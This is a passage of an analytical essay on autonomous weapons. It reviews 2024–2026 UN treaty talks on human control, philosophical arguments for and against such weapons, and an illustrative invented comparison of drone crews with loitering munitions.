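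Existing law and procedure are enough only if people follow them. The law already required verification at Minab, yet vetting was reportedly optional. NATO's process may be as careful as Roorda describes, but the standard of meaningful human control is redundant only for an armed force that completes every step. Defenders of autonomous weapons who rely on control earlier in the process therefore have reason to support stricter checks on target files and lists, whether or not a machine fires the weapon.

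### What states have agreed

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Instead, a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each target, though senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. Roorda quotes the 2012 text as requiring anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the circumstances, so the policy leaves room for human control long before a weapon fires.

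Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and each has a veto because they decide by consensus. Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough (Reuters, via ThePrint, March 2026). Other states want new rules partly because existing law places duties on people and governments, not on machines.

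From 2024 to 2026 a group of experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the main parts of human control described in the draft at their last session: a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the time and area of an attack, a rule that only people may change the weapon's targets or mission, and a way to switch it off. Including a chain of command fits Ekelhof's view that control belongs to an organisation as well as an operator.

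The delegates also argued about where human judgement happens. The draft definition excluded weapons whose targets people had already chosen. One change to the draft required people to have determined the moment of attack too. According to another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected that once planners have fixed a specific target, a person has already made the critical judgement. Ekelhof makes the same argument. Accepting the objection would keep more weapons outside the rules.

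The experts adopted their report by consensus in early September. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the report no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethics. The terms other than ethics had supported the first of the four requirements, since a commander who cannot predict a weapon does not know what it will hit. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September preparatory meeting that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects. Türkiye stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording on control created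 no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a detailed account that plainly favours a treaty, that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Over the last two days, supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the final Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" and mentioned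 prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both had been removed because Russia objected.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The decision extends the expert work to 2028 and leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Even a binding text would apply only to autonomous weapons, so a commander who sends out such a weapon to hunt tanks could face stricter requirements than a commander who approves a strike from a file nobody has opened for years.

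Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. In 1997, after talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments wrote a separate treaty that did. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left.

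## Is autonomy a break with this history or a continuation of it?

A treaty that covers only autonomous weapons makes most sense if these weapons differ in kind from earlier ways of killing. If they mainly automate what targeting offices already did, it would regulate only the newest part of an old problem. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for both views, and some think autonomy continues this history and makes its worst features stronger.

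### Rules that people chose

The simplest argument that autonomy continues this history is that weapons have no minds. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), the ethicist Deane Baker argues that autonomous weapons reflect the intentions of the people who use them, so nobody hands a machine the decision to kill. Kevin Jon Heller, who had earlier worked out which drone-strike signatures could be lawful, makes a similar argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

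1. A machine with no understanding or aims of its own cannot make a moral decision. It can only carry out rules.
2. People write those rules, and people choose where and when to release the weapon.
3. Whoever makes those choices has decided to kill, whichever tool does the killing.
4. The decision to kill therefore stays with people, where it has always been.

Critics mostly accept that machines do not decide as people do. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, the political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic object that a machine would still fill a role that used to require human judgement.

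The claim that people write the rules is easier to attack. It holds for a landmine, which explodes under a given weight, and for the doctrine statements that Aegis crews write. It holds less well for a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled pictures. Developers choose the pictures and the labels, but nobody writes down what makes something a tank, and nobody may be able to state the rule afterwards. This weakens the second step but does not refute it, because somebody still decides to use the weapon knowing this.

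Heller also points to older weapons and methods whose users did not know whom they would hit. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine waited underwater and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic reply that the AI weapons that worry critics would choose targets by much broader criteria than CAPTOR did, and that a soldier who fires into a wood still understands what it means to kill someone. Heller is right that ignorance of the victims is not new, since the crews who bombed Hamburg knew less about the people below them than the user of a tank-hunting weapon knows about its likely targets.

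The philosopher Michael Robillard reaches the same conclusion in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He argues that if an autonomous weapon really makes decisions, it is an agent and can bear responsibility for them. If it does not, it resembles an institution that people have built into a machine, and the morally relevant choices are theirs. The comparison with an institution fits the history of targeting offices well.

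But the history also shows that keeping choices human can mean little. As far as outsiders know, people made every important choice that led to the strike on the school at Minab, but none of them is known to have chosen to bomb a school. Even if Robillard is right that people are responsible for an autonomous weapon, it doesn't follow that anyone has thought about the person it kills.

Continuity with earlier targeting bureaucracies does not settle whether to allow autonomous weapons. The Nation agrees that people stay responsible for what they deploy but still supports a ban, arguing that these weapons escape human control once launched, much as poison gas does. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller supports using them if they come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and promises to join the campaign against them if they cannot.

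### The judgement that the procedure hid

In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker argues for continuity as a warning. He thinks that any organisation that runs on procedures needs people who interpret them and notice when a case does not fit the categories. But the organisation cannot admit this, because its authority depends on appearing to follow rules. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". People get round it by using their judgement while seeming only to follow the procedure. A reformer who looks only at the written steps sees their hesitation as delay, and software that encodes those steps leaves their judgement out.

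Baker's example of such a reformer is Alex Karp, the head of Palantir. Karp admires bee swarms, in which scouts pass on what they have found without weekly reports or meetings. Baker answers that meetings gave people a chance to notice that the categories had stopped fitting. In its own 1998 targeting guide, the air force had warned that the best analysis was reasoned thought, "not a checklist".

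The British-led shifts of 2003 support this argument, since officers slowed the process in ways that no rule spelled out. Other cases fit it less well. The people who maintained the Minab entry had years to use their discretion to correct it, but did not. Discretion did not always serve justice either. Officials in Vinh Binh province used theirs to stop a raid on suspects who supposedly had government connections.

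Software can also enforce caution. A program that blocked any target whose file nobody had checked within a year would have held back the Minab strike, however busy the staff were. Baker's criticism therefore applies to what designers chose to encode, not to encoding itself.

Maven reduces the room for judgement, but an officer still approves each target. A weapon that selects its own targets leaves no room for judgement after launch. If Baker is right about how procedures work, such a weapon would continue the written part of the old targeting process but end the unwritten part.

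### Nobody to appeal to

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was among the best-known advocates of the view that autonomy is a break. Heyns (2017) called it "death by algorithm". His argument starts from human dignity, the idea that nobody should treat a person as a mere object. Someone facing an enemy soldier can surrender, plead or simply hope, but Heyns argued that someone facing an autonomous weapon has no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is only a machine on the other side. He concluded that the machine reduces its target to an object to destroy.

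One objection is that most people in this history could not appeal to anyone either. Families in Tokyo had no contact with the bomber crews above them, and Zemari Ahmadi did not know that a drone was following him through Kabul. Analysts had also learned to treat people as objects. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes an American intelligence source who said that a hunted person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning a search term such as a telephone number.

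Heyns partly answers this with the phrase "futile or not". Ahmadi's chances were poor, but the crew included people who could have noticed the child on the screen and stopped. Renic and Schwarz add that an autonomous weapon and a piloted drone may carry the same missiles and do the same damage, but they think the offence to dignity lies in how the target was chosen, by a system that cannot weigh what a person is worth.

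This means no result could count against the argument. Even if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, its victims would still have been killed by a machine. Heller considers this the basic fault of such arguments, since they would forbid a weapon that saved lives. Heyns's supporters can reply that people already reject some practices, such as torture, even when they would be useful. But torture harms its victim in a distinct way, and it is less clear that a man killed without warning loses anything more because no person saw him on a screen.

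Heyns still influenced the law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, on which Heyns then sat, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they had established that their use would respect the right to life.

### Nobody to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow identified a different problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). Other writers call it the responsibility gap.

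1. Nobody may fight a war in a way that causes deaths for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes kill in ways that neither its programmers nor its commander ordered or could foresee.
3. It would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for those deaths, and pointless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

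Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that blaming the commander would be unfair. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites, even if he could not have predicted which child it would bite. Commanders can likewise be blamed for releasing a weapon they knew to be unpredictable or had not bothered to test. Blaming them would be unfair only when a well-tested weapon, used sensibly, does something nobody could have expected, and ordinary bombs also go astray through unforeseeable faults.

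The law may still leave a gap in responsibility even though morality does not. In *Out of the Loop*, Brown (2016) relays the argument that courts cannot try a weapon and that criminal liability would probably reach only people who intended to break the law. But that gap already exists. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike, and the assessments that Azmat Khan obtained from the air war against Islamic State recorded no disciplinary action. Commanders and courts seldom blamed anyone for older strikes, although there was somebody to blame in principle.

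*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, published in Responsible Statecraft, goes much further, arguing that for the first time since governments wrote down the laws of war, whatever determines who dies can neither appear in court nor explain itself. Its main examples, Lavender and the AI tools in the war with Iran, do not support this. Officers used them to prepare strikes that other people approved, and those people could appear in court if any government wanted them to. The novelty is that an approver may have to say, truthfully, that he does not know why the program picked the target.

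Responsible Statecraft also cites the legal scholar Laurie Blank on errors that developers make while training a program, years before those errors kill anyone. The Minab entry involved the same kind of delay between error and death, but no machine learning. A rule giving independent investigators access to the records after every such death, as they have after air crashes, would help with both kinds of error.

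### The freedom to hold fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, the lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) avoid most of these difficulties by assuming the other side's main claim, that autonomous weapons can follow the law of war as well as soldiers or better. They still find a reason to object to the weapons.

Shany and Shereshevsky's reason is that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it. They borrow an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly "a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value the mere possibility that a person will do something other than what the war effort requires, whether from pity,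 principle or whim, though they do not claim that soldiers are usually kind. An autonomous weapon removes that possibility, and machines could end up using all the force the law allows in wars where people would have used only some of it.

This argument has several problems. The law may not oblige a soldier to fire, but a commander can, so the freedom to refuse depends on how an armed force treats people who use it. In Afghanistan, for example, air force leaders told pilots that nobody would discipline them for bringing their bombs home. Restraint also comes from commanders, who leave most lawful targets alone because they have better uses for their weapons. They could continue to do so by choosing where and when to launch autonomous weapons. Heller adds that sparing an enemy can have bad consequences later, and that the emotions behind mercy come with others that lead to massacres.

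Shany and Shereshevsky concede that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection, and that a machine that sometimes held fire as people do would weaken it, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. A programmer could easily add a rule against shooting people who are bathing or half-dressed. That rule would spare the man with the trousers, though it is doubtful that this would count as mercy.

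Their claim that decision-support software leaves human agency intact is harder to accept. They think an officer who defers to a program has still chosen to defer. By that test, the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was as free as Orwell. But Orwell could see the man holding up his trousers. The officer saw a name and checked that it belonged to a man, so little in front of him could have changed his mind. The freedom to refuse matters much less when people see nothing that might make them want to refuse.

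### Machines without anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that taking human emotions out of war would make it less cruel. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, rage or revenge, or because exhaustion and stress make them misread what they see. Designers can build robots without emotions that cloud judgement, and a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so Arkin concludes that robots could behave better than soldiers.

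The Vincennes illustrates Arkin's point, since its sailors misread under stress what their computer had tracked correctly. Heller (2023) argues more generally that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and never panics.

Heller also thinks that much of the law suits machines because it depends on visible facts. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and his surrender counts only once he shows it, for example with raised hands or a white flag. Visible facts are less useful for judging most of the people on American kill lists, who wore no uniform. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

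The evidence that machines will see better is thinner. Schwarz and Renic traced some of Heller's figures to companies with products to sell. One figure, a claim of nearly 95 per cent certainty, came from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. If a weapon that was right 95 per cent of the time looked at 1,000 men, 20 of them armed fighters, it would pick out 19 of the fighters and 49 of the other men. Heller's forecast does not depend on that product, since it rests on the belief that machines will keep improving and soldiers will not. Each side calls the other's confidence a kind of faith, but events could at least prove Heller's forecast wrong.

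A deeper reply to Arkin is that many atrocities were orderly. Renic and Schwarz contrast killing in the heat of passion with what the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence". One of their examples is the British campaign against the Boers, in which Lord Kitchener's columns swept the country in drives like a sporting shoot and reported a weekly "bag". Another is the Nazi camps, where guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. They use these extreme cases to show how such violence works, not to equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

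Their explanation comes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to their superiors. Routinisation breaks the work into steps that raise no moral question. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human. Henry Nash, who nominated nuclear targets in the 1950s, recalled something like all three.

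Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen each condition. Operators will defer to the machine's apparent expertise, specialists will divide the work further, and the target will become a set of data points that match a category. They therefore see these weapons as a continuation of systematic killing that also adds dangers of its own. Kalpouzos (2020) similarly argues in *Double Elevation* that autonomy is not a change of paradigm. Armies have long used technology to distance themselves from the enemy and from their own human failings, and each step has left less room for judgement and weakened responsibility for it.

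Arkin and his critics are largely talking about different kinds of killing. A machine doesn't feel fear, so it would not have misread the Vincennes's display for that reason. But it would also have carried out Cherwell's plan to make a third of Germany homeless, and done so without hesitation, as people mostly did. Such a machine helps when the orders are sound and the danger comes from how a soldier might act, but it makes matters worse when the orders are wrong and a soldier might have balked.

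Renic and Schwarz take their examples from the worst systematic violence, which makes systems look more dangerous than they are. Collateral damage estimates and no-strike lists are also systems, and they exist to save people. Renic and Schwarz's prediction that autonomy will intensify the old dangers is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### One signature, two ways to apply it

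An example makes the disagreement easier to judge. Suppose intelligence staff write a signature for rocket teams: two or more men lift a tube over a metre long from a pickup truck at night, within two kilometres of a known launch site. A drone crew can watch a valley and fire a missile at men who match the signature, or a loitering weapon can circle for hours and dive on whatever matches.

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose 100 groups fit the signature in one season, 90 of them rocket teams and 10 of them farmers moving irrigation pipe.

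| Who or what applies the signature | Groups that fit it | Rocket teams attacked | Groups of farmers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive drone crew | 100 | 81 | 4 |
| Drone crew already convinced | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Loitering weapon | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Better loitering weapon, used ten times as widely | 1,000 | 900 | 20 |

The attentive crew keeps watching after a match. It recognises six groups of farmers and lets nine rocket teams go, mostly by mistake and perhaps once out of pity. The convinced crew, like the one in Kabul, treats nearly everything it sees as confirmation. The better loitering weapon's sensors can tell most irrigation pipes from rockets.

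Staff judge the signature itself in the same office, and equally early, whether the strike uses a crew or a loitering weapon. With a crew, somebody also judges whether the men there that night are what the signature is meant to find, but with the loitering weapon the last human judgement comes at launch, hours before the men arrive.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey divides human control into five levels, which Kalpouzos sets out:

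1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
3. a program selects the target and a person must approve it;
4. a program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it;
5. a program selects and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey thinks only levels 1 and 2 can be morally justified. The drone crew works at level 1 and the loitering weapon at level 5. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how much a person judges, but at level 5 nobody judges the particular case, which is a difference in kind.

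The same is true of the chance of refusal, which may be small with a crew but is zero with a weapon that nobody can recall. Yet in the table, this difference in kind matters little for the farmers if the crew is already convinced, since nine groups die with the crew and ten with the weapon. It matters a great deal if the crew is attentive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. That would give people time to refuse, though the Kabul crews had eight hours and did not refuse.

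Scale is only a difference of degree, but it could lead to more deaths than any of the others. A crew can follow one truck at a time, and an air force has a limited number of crews, but one officer might launch dozens of loitering weapons in an evening. The better weapon in the table makes half as many mistakes per match as the attentive crew, but it kills five times as many groups of farmers because commanders use it ten times as widely. Those commanders would point out that it also stops far more rocket teams. Barack Obama said the machinery of the drone campaign "started becoming too easy", and that campaign still needed a crew for every aircraft.

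An autonomous weapon's strikes might be easier to explain than those carried out by people. A weapon with fixed rules can transmit a record of the tube's length, the truck's position and the time, whereas a crew explaining a mistake may honestly remember seeing a rocket. If the weapon uses a trained classifier, the record may contain little more than a score. Responsible Statecraft also warns that developers may train such programs on the results of earlier campaigns. If officials counted unidentified dead men as fighters, the program would learn to classify similar men as fighters too. How well anyone can explain a strike therefore depends on the weapon's design. The drone campaign set a low standard, since American officials never explained the Khashamir strike to Faisal bin Ali Jaber.

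The staff who wrote the signature, the lawyers who cleared it and the commander who authorised its use could be to blame in both cases. The loitering weapon removes the crew, the only people who could have seen a pipe and fired anyway. Criminal law depends heavily on what people knew and intended, so an attack that would have been a crime by the crew may count as an accident on the commander's part. This is a difference of kind, although few crews have ever been tried.

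Autonomy also removes witnesses. Much of what the public knows about signature strikes and Lavender came from people who did the work and later spoke to reporters. If the loitering weapon dives on a group of farmers, its operators may learn only that it found a match, and nobody will know about the irrigation pipe unless someone goes to the valley and looks.
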